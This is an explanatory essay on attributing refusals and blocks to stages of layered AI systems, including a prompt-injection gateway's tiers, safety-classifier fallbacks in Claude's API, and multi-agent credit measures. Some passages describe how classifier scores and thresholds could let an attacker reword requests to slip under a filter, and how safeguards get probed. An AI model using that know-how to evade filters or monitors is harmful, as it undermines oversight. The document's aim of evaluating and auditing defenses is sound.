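The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a better test in *Causes and Explanations*. They describe a system as a set of equations, each giving the state of one part in terms of the others. An investigator can then change one part on paper while holding others fixed.

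Halpern later revised the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). In this version, the investigator may hold any parts in the state they had in the actual run, and then changes the suspected part. If the outcome changes, the suspected part was a cause.

When the pharmacy's filters run one after the other, the second filter blocks nothing in the actual run because it never receives the request. If we keep the second filter from blocking and change the first filter's verdict to "pass", the request reaches the model, so the first filter caused the refusal.

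In the side-by-side arrangement, the second filter's actual state was "block". With it held there, the request is refused whatever the first filter does, so neither verdict is a cause by itself. Changing both verdicts changes the outcome, so the revised definition treats the pair as the cause and each filter as part of it. The original definition also let the investigator set the second filter to "pass", a state it never had, which makes each filter a cause on its own.

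Researchers still argue over the details. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) derives a constraint from the ordinary meaning of those two terms and argues that both main theories in this tradition violate it. For a product with filters, the larger difficulty is practical, because the investigator has to know how the parts are connected and what each would have returned, including parts that never ran.

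### Degree of responsibility

Calling each filter "part of a cause" does not show how close it came to deciding the matter alone. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the yes-or-no answer into a number:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this part alone makes the difference. (The word "responsibility" has a narrow meaning here and does not imply a duty to answer for the outcome.)

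Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, gives the example of an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five voters have to switch before any remaining vote is decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1.

A system might block a request when at least two of its five classifiers flag it. If four flag it, any one of those flags becomes decisive only when two of the other three are removed, so k is 2 and each of the four classifiers has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. The fifth has a degree of 0. If only two classifiers had flagged the request, each of them would have had a degree of 1.

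This formula counts every change equally, although an engineer may consider overturning a large classifier a bigger change than overturning a keyword list. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses a variant that replaces k with the total weight of the parts that have to change.

Chockler and Halpern define a separate measure, the degree of blame, for someone who does not know all the facts. It is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the person considers possible. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, the marksman with the live round has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

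### The BARBICAN gateway

Developers also need to know whether a component is worth keeping, which they cannot learn from a single request. They usually run an ablation study, in which they switch off one part, repeat the benchmark and count the correct results they lose. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş used BARBICAN, the fail-closed gateway that screens an agent's tool calls, to test how far such counts can be trusted. BARBICAN looks for prompt injections, instructions an attacker has hidden in text the agent will read.

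According to its documentation, the gateway has four tiers. The first matches known patterns, and the second compares a text's meaning with categories of attack. The third sets two thresholds for the resulting score. Texts that score between the thresholds go to the fourth tier, the arbitrator, a small neural network that labels each one malicious or benign.

The benchmark had 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. In the ordinary run, 7,453 reached the arbitrator, and 96.8 percent of those were attacks, because the earlier tiers had already cleared most of the harmless prompts. The arbitrator labeled 6,111 malicious and 1,342 benign. The gateway blocked all the prompts labeled malicious. A benign label releases a prompt only if a further rule allows it, and the rule allowed 12 of the 1,342.

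Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared four operations that researchers all report as ablation:

- *Deletion* switches the component off.
- *Substitution* lets the component run but overwrites its verdict with a fixed one.
- *Repair* corrects a fault in the component and changes nothing else.
- *Transplant* puts a different, independently tested component in its place.

Deletion is the usual method. In a sample of 19 layered defenses against prompt injection, 16 were evaluated by removing or isolating their parts, and none by using a fixed verdict.

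### What deletion and substitution counted

Switching the arbitrator off leaves open what should happen to the 7,453 prompts it would have received. The researchers tried three answers.

| What happens to the arbitrator's prompts | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| They go on as if allowed (fail-open) | 674 |
| They stay unresolved, and nearly all are blocked (fail-closed) | 135 |
| They count as malicious, as in the gateway's own fallback | 12 |

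The same component therefore appears 56 times as important in the top row as in the bottom row. An ordinary ablation table would report the figure from the top row, where the gateway misses 673 more attacks and stops blocking one harmless prompt.

Most of those 673 attacks had little to do with the arbitrator's judgment. With the arbitrator off, the rule that blocks unresolved cases no longer applied to its prompts. A later check stopped 6,767 of them, and the other 686 got through. The working gateway had also released 12 of those 686, which leaves 674 changes. Only one of the 19 defenses in the sample came with an explanation of what its deletion did with the traffic.

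Substitution avoids this problem because the rest of the gateway works as before. When the researchers fixed the verdict at "malicious", 12 decisions changed, all for the better, because the arbitrator had released 12 attacks. When they fixed it at "benign", 140 decisions changed, and each one let an attack through.

Together these are 152 prompts. The arbitrator has only two possible verdicts, so these are exactly the cases in which the opposite verdict would have changed the outcome. It was a decision point for 0.6 percent of the benchmark. (Activation patching is the same operation inside a network.)

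### Why no classifier could have done better

The limit of 152 follows from the gateway's rules. Among the prompts that reach the arbitrator, a benign verdict would release only 152. The gateway blocks the rest whether the verdict is benign or malicious. Replacing the classifier used as the arbitrator can therefore change at most 152 decisions, however much the two classifiers' verdicts differ on the other prompts.

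The same reasoning limits how many *correct* decisions a better classifier could add. With a dummy classifier that always answers "malicious", the gateway blocks everything in B. A real classifier changes the outcome only when it releases a prompt in A. Each harmless prompt it releases adds one correct decision and each attack it releases removes one, so its gain over the dummy is at most the number of harmless prompts in A.

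In BARBICAN, that number was zero. About 237 harmless prompts reached the arbitrator, but the release rule would not have released any of them, whatever the verdict, so a perfect classifier could at best have tied with the dummy.

The argument requires that the arbitrator's verdicts do not affect prompts outside B, that the release rule depends only on whether the verdict was malicious or benign, and that one prompt's verdict does not change how later prompts are treated. BARBICAN has one rule that violates the last condition, but it was never triggered in the ordinary run.

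Two further experiments confirmed the limit. The arbitrator had a software fault that garbled its input by inserting unknown-word markers between words. Fixing it raised the arbitrator's AUC on the whole benchmark from 0.39 to 0.86, where guessing gives 0.5. Yet the gateway caught slightly fewer attacks, 80.34 percent compared with 80.67 percent before. The repaired arbitrator labeled prompts "benign" about twice as often, and 93 percent of those labels were wrong because nearly every prompt it received was an attack. The gateway released 53 of these prompts, compared with 12 before.

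The researchers then replaced the arbitrator with Prompt Guard 2, a much stronger public classifier. It correctly classified 202 prompts as harmless, but the gateway still blocked them all. The swap changed only 16 decisions, too few to distinguish from chance. Putting the same classifier in the earlier tier that compares meanings changed 1,015 decisions. The gateway caught more attacks and blocked fewer harmless prompts, because that tier's scores help determine where each prompt goes next.

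### How far the BARBICAN result carries

The researchers chose the experiments, and their group built BARBICAN. They recommend substitution, and the results from this system support that recommendation well, though they have no obvious motive to make their own arbitrator look useless. Their control run reproduced the gateway's recorded results prompt by prompt, and they published the records of every run. The benchmark is a weaker point, since the group's generator wrote 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts.

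They also simulated a pipeline of public classifiers in which the arbitrator did matter. Just under half of the prompts that reached it were attacks, and a benign verdict could release 2,009 prompts, of which 1,231 were harmless. The arbitrator made 519 more correct decisions than the better of the two fixed verdicts. Deleting it changed 2,253 or 1,288 decisions, depending on how deletion was defined, while the two fixed verdicts changed 1,288 and 721. Deletion was therefore less misleading here than in BARBICAN, where it went wrong because the earlier tiers left the arbitrator almost nothing but attacks and the release rule was strict.

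In an earlier version of BARBICAN, the gateway's memory of known attacks still contained entries from the benchmark, and 18,830 prompts reached the arbitrator. A benign verdict could release 4,735 of them, including 3,309 harmless ones. After the team removed those entries, there were no harmless prompts left that the arbitrator could release, which made it almost irrelevant.

### Sharing credit among parts that need each other

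Substitution changes one part at a time, so it cannot show how much several parts contribute together. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the best-known way to divide credit for a joint result among the parts.

A hypothetical question-answering pipeline has a generator and two search tools, one based on keywords and one on embeddings. The generator alone answers 40 percent of questions correctly. With either search tool it answers 70 percent, and adding the other doesn't help because both find the same passages. Without the generator, the pipeline can't answer any questions.

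Suppose the parts join an empty pipeline one at a time. A part's Shapley value is the number of percentage points it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order.

| Order of joining | Generator | Keyword search | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, keyword, embedding | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Generator, embedding, keyword | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Keyword, generator, embedding | 70 | 0 | 0 |
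| Embedding, generator, keyword | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Keyword, embedding, generator | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding, keyword, generator | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **60** | **5** | **5** |

The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. If v(S) is the score of a pipeline that contains only the parts in S, and n is the number of parts, then part i receives:

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

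The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The values always add up to the score of the full pipeline, which is 70 here.

*Leave-one-out* removes each part from the full pipeline in turn and records how many points the score drops. Here the drop is 70 for the generator. It is 0 for each search tool, because the other tool takes over. An engineer who deleted both tools because each had a drop of 0 would lose 30 points.

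But leave-one-out correctly shows that she can drop one tool without losing anything, which the Shapley values do not show. Leave-one-out is therefore better for someone who wants to cut costs by removing a single part. The Shapley value is better for dividing credit among the parts, for example when different suppliers built them. Both methods share the difficulty with deletion, because somebody still has to decide what the pipeline does when a part is absent.

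Shapley values also take many benchmark runs to compute, one for each combination of parts. Three parts have eight combinations, counting the empty one, and ten parts have 1,024. Leave-one-out on ten parts takes 11 runs.

*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared leave-one-out with methods that test many combinations, using teams of language-model agents on four benchmarks. The two approaches usually ranked the agents similarly, with average correlations between 0.66 and 0.82 for the different kinds of change tested. Leave-one-out used between 2.2 and 11.9 times fewer tokens. It did worst on a set of office tasks where two agents had identical roles, like the search tools above, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.50.

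### Reading a router's preferences

Some routers learn from experience, and their stored weights record which models they have learned to favor. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (Armstrong, 2026) proposes using these weights themselves as a measure, called BOHM. It applies to routers arranged as a tree, in which one router picks a group of models and another picks a model within that group.

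The calculation multiplies the weights along the path to each model and requires no reruns. If the top router gives group A a weight of 0.6, and the router inside A gives its two models 0.7 and 0.3, those models receive 0.42 and 0.18. These add up to the group's 0.6, so the same weights describe preferences among groups and among individual models.

Armstrong compared BOHM with exact Shapley values for 18 language models, using every model's result on each of 880 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. To calculate the Shapley values, he counted a set of models as successful if at least one of them solved the problem, so the models that solved it split one point equally.

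He then compared each ranking with the models' actual pass rates, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and averages 0 when they are unrelated.

| Measure | Agreement with pass rates | Model results used |
|---|---|---|
| BOHM, one training run of the router | 0.739 on average | 880 |
| BOHM, average of 20 runs | 0.928 | 17,600 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.980 | 15,840 |

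The Shapley values required much more data than the router's weights, so this result doesn't show that the Shapley value is the better method. The router's weights were available as soon as a single run finished, and that run tried only one model on each problem. Computing the Shapley values required first running all 18 models on all 880 problems, and anyone with those results can look up the pass rates directly.

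The BOHM figures also depend on how the tree groups the models. Armstrong grouped the models by their LiveCodeBench scores. With random groups, the average agreement for one run fell from 0.739 to 0.507.

The two measures differ most when a router has learned a poor preference. In another experiment, the language model GLM-5.1 chose among five other models offered as tools. It sent 69 percent of LiveCodeBench problems to DeepSeek-V3.2, although gpt-oss-120b did better on the same 100 problems. BOHM ranked DeepSeek first, which correctly describes where the requests went. The Shapley values, calculated by offering GLM-5.1 every possible combination of tools, put gpt-oss-120b first.

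Across 35 such combinations of model and benchmark, agreement between the two rankings ranged from −0.80 to 1.00. A developer with both rankings can see that the router is neglecting a good model, which she might conclude is weak if she had only BOHM.

### How the replacement changes the ranking

A component's measured importance also depends on what replaces it. Lu and colleagues compared several changes to the same agents, most of which ran on GPT-5.4. They removed an agent, switched its language model to the open GPT-OSS-120B, or kept its model and improved its prompt. The table shows Shapley values for two important agents, in percentage points of task success.

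| Agent | Removed | Given another model | Given a better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator, in every team that had one | −16 to −34 | −4 to +3 | No single pattern |
| Coder, in programming teams without an orchestrator | −62 to −64 | Success fell | About +2 to +3 |

The orchestrator looks indispensable when it is removed, because the other agents depend on it to divide the work. Changing its model hardly matters, because a different one can do the same job. Removing the coder was disastrous because no other agent could edit the program, but giving it a better prompt barely helped. On the office tasks, better prompts helped most when given to the analytics and calendar agents.

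Some of the reordering may be noise, because the typical effect of a different model was only 1.2 percentage points and the researchers estimated the effects on 100 tasks per benchmark. The gap between the effects of removing an orchestrator and changing its model is far too large and consistent to be noise.

Measuring the effect of the wrong change can lead developers to improve an agent that helps the team less. One existing method decides which agent's prompt to improve by removing agents and computing Shapley values from the results. When Lu and colleagues improved the one agent it picked, the teams' average success rate was 44.2 percent. When they picked the agent by measuring the effect of better prompts directly, the rate was 48.0 percent with leave-one-out and 49.1 percent with Shapley values.

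The ranking of agents also depends on which result the researchers measure. In a medical system, they replaced each agent's model and scored both diagnostic accuracy and ethical reasoning. The ranking by accuracy was almost the reverse of the ranking by ethics. Replacing the specialist's model, for example, lowered accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 6 percentage points. Researchers can therefore say which agent matters most only for a specified change and a specified result.

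Substitution is also limited when a component returns text. A filter returns one of two verdicts, so the tester has only two constants to try. With a generator or an orchestrator, the result depends on which replacement text the tester chooses.

### What each measure needs

| Question | Measure | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Would another verdict have changed the outcome? | Substitution | Control over the verdict, and a rerun of the later stages |
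| Which of several sufficient parts caused it, and how nearly did each decide it alone? | Halpern–Pearl definition, degree of responsibility | The wiring, and what every part did and would have done |
| Can we do without this part? | Deletion or leave-one-out | A way to switch it off, a stated rule for its traffic, and one rerun of the benchmark per part |
| Would a better part help? | Repair or transplant | The better part, and a rerun |
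| How should we divide the credit? | Shapley value | Runs of all combinations, or an estimate from some of them |
| What has the router learned to prefer? | BOHM | The router's stored weights |

BARBICAN gives nearly the same answers every time, so one rerun per operation was enough. A pipeline whose models pick words at random needs many reruns, for the same reason that tests of a decisive error do. Reruns can be expensive. On one planning benchmark, Lu and colleagues spent an average of $264 per team structure to run every combination of agents, and $57 for leave-one-out.

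They also tried a $7 shortcut, in which a language model read the records and predicted what would have happened without certain agents. Its predictions were wrong in 30 to 52 percent of cases on that benchmark, and it mostly predicted success where the reduced team failed. Stronger models were not consistently more accurate.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) presents a better way to measure each agent's contribution from a single recorded run. The method has a language model trace each graded point in the final answer back through the messages to the agents that supplied it, then applies the Shapley formula to the resulting diagram. On 50 medical questions answered by three agents, its rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.81 with those from exact Shapley values, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out. It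 needed about 14 model calls per question, while leave-one-out needed 55 and the exact calculation 96.

In that test, the agents worked independently, as the theory behind the method requires. In more complicated teams, Jiang and colleagues found that some agents supplied little of the content but could still ruin the result when the researchers corrupted their output. A method that follows content into the answer will also tend to miss omissions. In the pharmacy's sales report, it could trace the wrong total to the orchestrator's brief, but it would miss the remark that the orchestrator failed to pass on, because that remark left no content to follow.

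Investigators can sometimes use substitution when people make the final decision, too. The hiring experiment did this with a simulated AI, and the software fault in Allegheny County did something similar by accident. It would be unethical for an employer to give real applicants false scores, but it could hide the scores for a random share of applications and compare how often recruiters reject applicants with and without visible scores. This would measure the effect of showing a score at all, and the employer would only need to record which applications had one.

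## Making decision points visible

To test a component by substitution, an engineer has to know what it did in the normal run. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş therefore had their gateway, BARBICAN, store 51 values for every prompt, including each stage's score and verdict and the thresholds in force. These traces differed from the gateway's documentation in ten respects. One stage that was supposed to adjust its thresholds to recent traffic kept them fixed. Most detections came from steps outside the four documented tiers, including five handwritten rules that send prompts to review, so an auditor who relied on the documentation would have looked for those decisions in the wrong place.

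### A record of one request

A useful record has an entry for every stage that acted. Each entry contains the stage's input, its verdict, any threshold, the rule that turned the verdict into an action, and what happened next. It also shows who chose the settings and whether later stages could still have changed the result. Here is an invented record for the pharmacy customer who asked about ibuprofen.

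| | Input filter | Router | Restricted model | Output check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Her message | Her message | Her message | Letter B |
| Verdict | Pass (score 0.03) | Restricted model (score 0.62) | Letter B | Pass (score 0.01) |
| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.50 | None | 0.80 |
| Rule | Block at or above threshold | Restricted model at or above threshold | Send one of three approved letters | Replace at or above threshold |
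| What happened next | Went to router | Went to restricted model | Went to output check | Customer received letter B |
| Who configured it | Security team, 3 March | Supplier's default, never changed | Legal department, 12 January | Security team, 3 March |
| Could she still get an answer? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Result with another verdict | Refused | Answered in 19 of 20 reruns | Refused | Refused |

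The software can fill in the first six rows if the pharmacy keeps a history of its settings. It can work out the seventh from how the stages are connected. Filling in the last row requires rerunning the request with a substituted verdict, and the router's entry requires several reruns because the full model picks its words partly at random. The record needs both of the last two rows because a stage can settle a refusal that would have happened anyway.

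The pharmacy would probably not rerun every request. It could rerun those that customers complain about, or a random sample. It would need the original message and the old version of each component, because a rerun with a newer model shows only what the newer model would do.

### Settings that a model's name does not reveal

The row on configuration matters because a system can change while its model stays the same. In spring 2026 many users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes, none of which replaced the model.

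The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* gives the dates of three changes. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times, and it reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn instead of once after an hour of inactivity. It fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of replies, then removed it four days later after broader tests showed a 3 percent drop in quality.

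The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so the decline was hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A log of the model's name alone would have shown nothing unusual, but one that also recorded the effort setting, the system prompt version and the text that actually reached the model would have let a user match the decline to a date and a cause.

### What Claude's API discloses

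Anthropic's programming interface provides part of such a record. When a classifier declines a request and the developer has turned on the fallback, the response contains four useful items:

- The *model field* names the model that produced the returned message.
- The *refusal category* gives the subject that triggered the classifier. The named categories are cybersecurity, biology, frontier model development, extraction of the model's reasoning, and general harms.
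- The *fallback block* marks the point in the reply where one model's output ends and another's begins. It names both models and repeats the category.
- The *usage list* has one entry for every attempt, with the number of tokens each model read and wrote.

In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a developer sends a request to Fable 5. Fable 5's classifier declines it under the cybersecurity category before the model writes anything, and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The response's model field shows Opus 4.8, and its usage list includes both attempts.

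The usage list is the most reliable of the four when a classifier interrupts a reply halfway. If the developer's program displays text as it arrives, the first event in the stream lists Fable 5 as the model, so a program that reads only that event will wrongly credit the whole reply to Fable 5. If the program waits for the finished reply, the API leaves out Fable 5's partial text, and only the usage list shows that Fable 5 wrote any.

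Unlike the pharmacy's record, these fields omit the classifier's score, its threshold and the passage that triggered it. The category can also be empty. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, June 2026) explains that a refusal by the model and a block by a classifier appear with the same stop reason, and that the category shows which classifier acted. A refusal with no category may therefore leave a developer unsure whether the model or a classifier refused.

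Anthropic has since added to these fields. According to the June guide, if the classifier acted before any text appeared, no event in the stream marked the switch, and developers had to check the usage list at the end to confirm it. In the current documentation, such a reply starts with a fallback block. The block described in the June guide listed the two models but not the reason for the switch.

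The developer receives all of this and decides what the user sees. In a forum thread titled *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, someone using Fable 5 in the programming tool Cursor suspected that Opus was answering some requests. Someone replied to confirm that Anthropic's system could make that switch, even in the middle of an answer, and said that Cursor had no separate indicator for it. Claude's own apps do show a notice and a label.

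### The gap left by sticky routing

After a conversation has fallen back once, the API normally sends later requests straight to the fallback model, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. This avoids sending Fable 5 requests that its classifier would probably decline. But because no model declines these later requests, their responses have no fallback block.

| | Turn on which Fable 5's classifier declined | Later turn under sticky routing |
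|---|---|---|
| Model field | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Fallback block | Present, with the category | Absent |
| Usage list | Fable 5, then Opus 4.8 as fallback | Opus 4.8 as fallback |
| Reason for the switch | In this response | Only in the earlier response |

If the third of 20 messages triggers the classifier and the conversation finishes within the hour, Opus answers that message and the 17 after it. A developer who counts fallback blocks will find only one of these 18 replies. Bricken and colleagues therefore recommend that developers check every turn's usage list, where the fallback model's entry has its own type.

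That check shows that a switch happened but not why. The developer can find the cause only if she kept the earlier response, so it makes sense to store that response's identifier with each later turn. Anthropic keeps a coded fingerprint of the start of the conversation and the name of the model that answered, but not the messages themselves. It also warns that the routing is not guaranteed, so Fable 5 may still receive a later message.

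Systems with several agents need a separate record for each agent. If a classifier declines one agent's request, only that agent moves to Opus, and the others stay on Fable 5. A report that names one model for the whole job would then be wrong about some of the work.

### Other providers and a common format

Other companies have disclosed different parts of the record. According to OpenAI's 2025 documentation, its Chat Completions interface returned the model's name, the reason the reply had ended (which could be a content filter), and a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration behind the model. Developers could tell from a new code that OpenAI had changed something, but not what it had changed.

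Google's Gemini interface, as documented in the same year, returned the model version, a reason if it had blocked the prompt, and a rating for each type of harm, from negligible to high. Developers could set the blocking threshold for several of these types. Claude's refusal fields contain neither a rating nor a threshold.

A product that combines several suppliers' models needs a common format for recording what they do. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for generative AI. It stores a request as a tree of "spans", one for each operation, such as a call to a model, an agent or a tool. The 2025 conventions had separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, which made a switch visible. They also had fields for token counts and the reason a reply ended. Recording prompts and replies was optional because they may contain personal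 data.

Those conventions were still under development and had no standard fields for recording a router's threshold, who set it, or whether a later stage could have changed the result. Developers could add their own fields, but two companies would probably choose different names and have to translate each other's records.

### Testing from outside which model answered

A user without access to any record has to rely on the output. The name a model gives when asked is weak evidence, because it depends on the model's training and system prompt. Statistical tests compare many replies instead.

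Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2025). The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several replies to each, and scores how similar pairs of replies are. If both sets come from the same model, two replies from different sets should be about as similar as two from the same set. The difference between the sets is:

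d = (similarity within the trusted set) + (similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (similarity between the sets)

If the averages were 0.62, 0.60 and 0.55, d would be 0.12. To check whether chance could explain this value, the tester mixes the replies, divides them at random into two new sets and recalculates d, then repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If only eight of the random divisions give a d of 0.12 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

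The test typically detected an altered model 77 percent of the time with about ten replies per prompt. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. The cause could be a different model, a compressed version of the right one, or other settings, and the test cannot be used to determine which.

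Occasional switches are much harder to detect. If a share p of the service's replies comes from another model, d falls to p² times its value for a complete replacement. At 5 percent, that is 1/400, so the 0.12 in the example would become 0.0003. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), by Cai and colleagues, also found that tests based on text alone work poorly when a provider swaps the model for only some requests or uses a lightly compressed version. Claude's fallbacks are harder still to detect because they depend on the subject, so harmless test prompts may never trigger one.

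Testers have no trusted copy of a closed model, but they can compare this month's replies with last month's, or the app's replies with the API's. Both comparisons can mislead, as the Claude Code episode shows. Claude Code's replies in April 2026 might have differed from those in February without any change to the model. A test of the API would have found nothing wrong, because the three changes did not affect it.

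If the provider labels its answers, reading the label is easier and more reliable. In *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, Le Goff advises anyone comparing models to check the label, because selecting the newer Fable 5.2 does not guarantee that it wrote the reply. In one independent evaluation, a request for a plan to make an application more secure went to Opus 4.8 instead.

### An automatic check for stages that cannot matter

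Even a complete log can hide a stage that does almost nothing. BARBICAN's arbitrator returned 7,453 verdicts, but the opposite verdict would have changed the outcome for only 152 prompts. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş turned substitution into a check that developers can run automatically whenever they change the software:

1. Run the benchmark normally, then again with the stage's verdict fixed at "benign". The result for "malicious" needs no further run, because the gateway would simply block everything that reaches the stage.
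2. Test whether the real stage makes significantly more correct decisions than each fixed verdict.
3. If a benign verdict could release at least 25 harmless inputs, test whether the stage also does better than random verdicts given in the same proportions.

If the stage fails any test, the check rejects the new version, unless the developers have declared the stage redundant.

The researchers tested this check on their simulated pipeline of public classifiers, with the arbitrator in many positions. They used about half of the positions to choose the limit of 25 and the other 42 to measure the results. At each position they introduced four faults, one at a time, and compared the check with two common alternatives. One compares the whole system's decisions with those of an earlier version, and the other monitors how well the classifier separates attacks from harmless inputs. The table shows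 how many of the 42 cases each method detected.

| Fault | Fixed-verdict check | Comparison with earlier version | Monitoring the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No benign verdict can release anything | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| Classifier's ranking reversed | 31 | 31 | 36 |
| Most of the ranking replaced by noise | 29 | 32 | 36 |
| Threshold moved | 8 | 15 | 0 |

The check was the only method that always found the first fault, in which the classifier works but its verdicts have no effect. Monitoring worked better for faults in the classifier itself. The comparison with an earlier version was best at finding a moved threshold.

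The study reports no false alarms among 17 fault-free stages, but it counts only stages that significantly outperformed both fixed verdicts. The check flagged the other 25 fault-free stages. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş do not treat those flags as errors, because the stages did no better than a fixed verdict. A development team would still have to deal with a rejected version at 25 of 42 positions, or 60 percent, although nothing had broken. A flag is best read as a reason to ask whether the stage is worth keeping.

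The researchers also found a stage of this kind in SafeHarness, a defense built by another group. SafeHarness calls a language model only after a text matches a known pattern, and the match alone raises the alarm. The model therefore cannot affect the alarm, but it can still rewrite the text the agent reads.

### Which questions each person can answer

A record helps only people who can see it and use it to answer their questions. Brännström and colleagues therefore define transparency as a relation between a system and a role, such as a job candidate or an auditor. They describe a role by the questions the person legitimately needs answered, what she knows about how the system is built, and which data from actual runs she can see. The system is transparent to her if that knowledge and data are enough to answer all her questions.

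The table applies this idea to the pharmacy. It assumes that the customer sees only the letter and the auditor sees the pharmacy's full record.

| Question | Customer | Pharmacy | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was I refused? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which stage settled the refusal? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who chose the threshold? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would the full model have answered? | No | After a rerun | If the pharmacy reruns the request |
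| Why did the scorer return 0.62? | No | Only with the supplier's help | Only with the supplier's help |

Partial access can be less informative than it looks. If a candidate can see six of the seven factors behind a score, she cannot tell how much any of the six contributed, because the seventh may have overridden them. For this reason, Brännström and colleagues' method does not assume that a visible factor influenced the result when a hidden path also leads there.

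In one example, a candidate rejected in the municipality's hiring process appeals, and the assessor sees every answer with its score. Two hostile answers scored zero, which makes sense, but sixteen very competent answers also scored low. The assessor cannot explain this because her records don't show whether software or an outsourced human evaluator scored the answers. The human evaluators took earlier answers into account, so the hostile ones might have lowered the later scores. Information about who or what scored the answers exists, but nobody has given the assessor's role access to it.

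According to the study, those undisclosed evaluators also prevented the human resources manager from tracing which steps handled personal data. She could do this before the municipality introduced the tool, but not if the tool took over the scoring. The tool improved some other answers. For example, staff had kept few notes of their meetings, so an appeals assessor could not tell from the records whether they had followed the planned procedure. With the tool doing the scoring, she could partly determine this. The researchers based these judgments on a model of the process and did not test whether real candidates or managers could find the answers. Their method also does not show whether a person would understand an answer.

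### What the EU's AI Act requires

Four articles of the AI Act are relevant to these records. The first three apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring.

| Article | Duty or right |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. |
| 13 | The provider must give deployers enough information to interpret the output, including how to collect and read the logs. |
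| 14 | The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. |
| 86 | A person significantly harmed by certain decisions can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. |

Article 12 sets purposes for the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. It prescribes specific contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the period of use and the people who verified the result. A recruitment system could probably satisfy the article without recording who set a cut-off or whether a recruiter could still have reversed it. Providers and deployers must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

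Article 86 comes closest to addressing decision points because it covers the system's role in the procedure, which an account of the final step alone would not explain. Brännström and colleagues suggest that an explanation is meaningful if it answers the questions a person in a given role legitimately needs answered. One of their examples is what a candidate would have scored with a different answer. Answering that question requires access to the scoring step and the ability to rerun it.

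These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, but it also depends on a system being classed as high-risk, so it is less clear when people can rely on it.

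### What a fuller record costs

The pharmacy's record contains a customer's question about her health. Deleting her message after a day would protect her privacy, but then nobody could rerun the request if she complained a week later. Retention can also discourage outside scrutiny. Anthropic requires all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some independent evaluators withheld their private test questions for that reason.

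Trade secrets are easier to accommodate. A supplier may not want competitors to see its scoring method, but it can show the details to a regulator or court, as the EU's highest court required in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The threshold and the name of the person who set it rarely reveal much about the method.

More detail can also make a record harder to use. At 51 values per prompt, one BARBICAN run over 25,000 prompts produces about 1.3 million values. An engineer investigating the customer's complaint would need all of the equivalent data, but the customer needs almost none of it. It would be enough to tell her that an automatic rule had classified her question as medical, that the assistant does not answer such questions, and that a pharmacist can.

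The most serious objection to disclosure is that it helps people evade filters. Suppose an attacker rewords a forbidden request three times and sees scores of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.51 against a threshold of 0.50. She knows she is getting closer. If she saw only three refusals, she would not know which change had helped. Anthropic gave a similar reason for initially hiding Fable 5's safeguard on frontier AI development.

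Anthropic now also makes probing more expensive. In June 2026 it did not charge for requests that a classifier declined before any output. By September it charged for them in three categories: biology, frontier model development, and extraction of the model's reasoning. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose categories with few false positives. Honest users also pay when those classifiers decline their requests by mistake.

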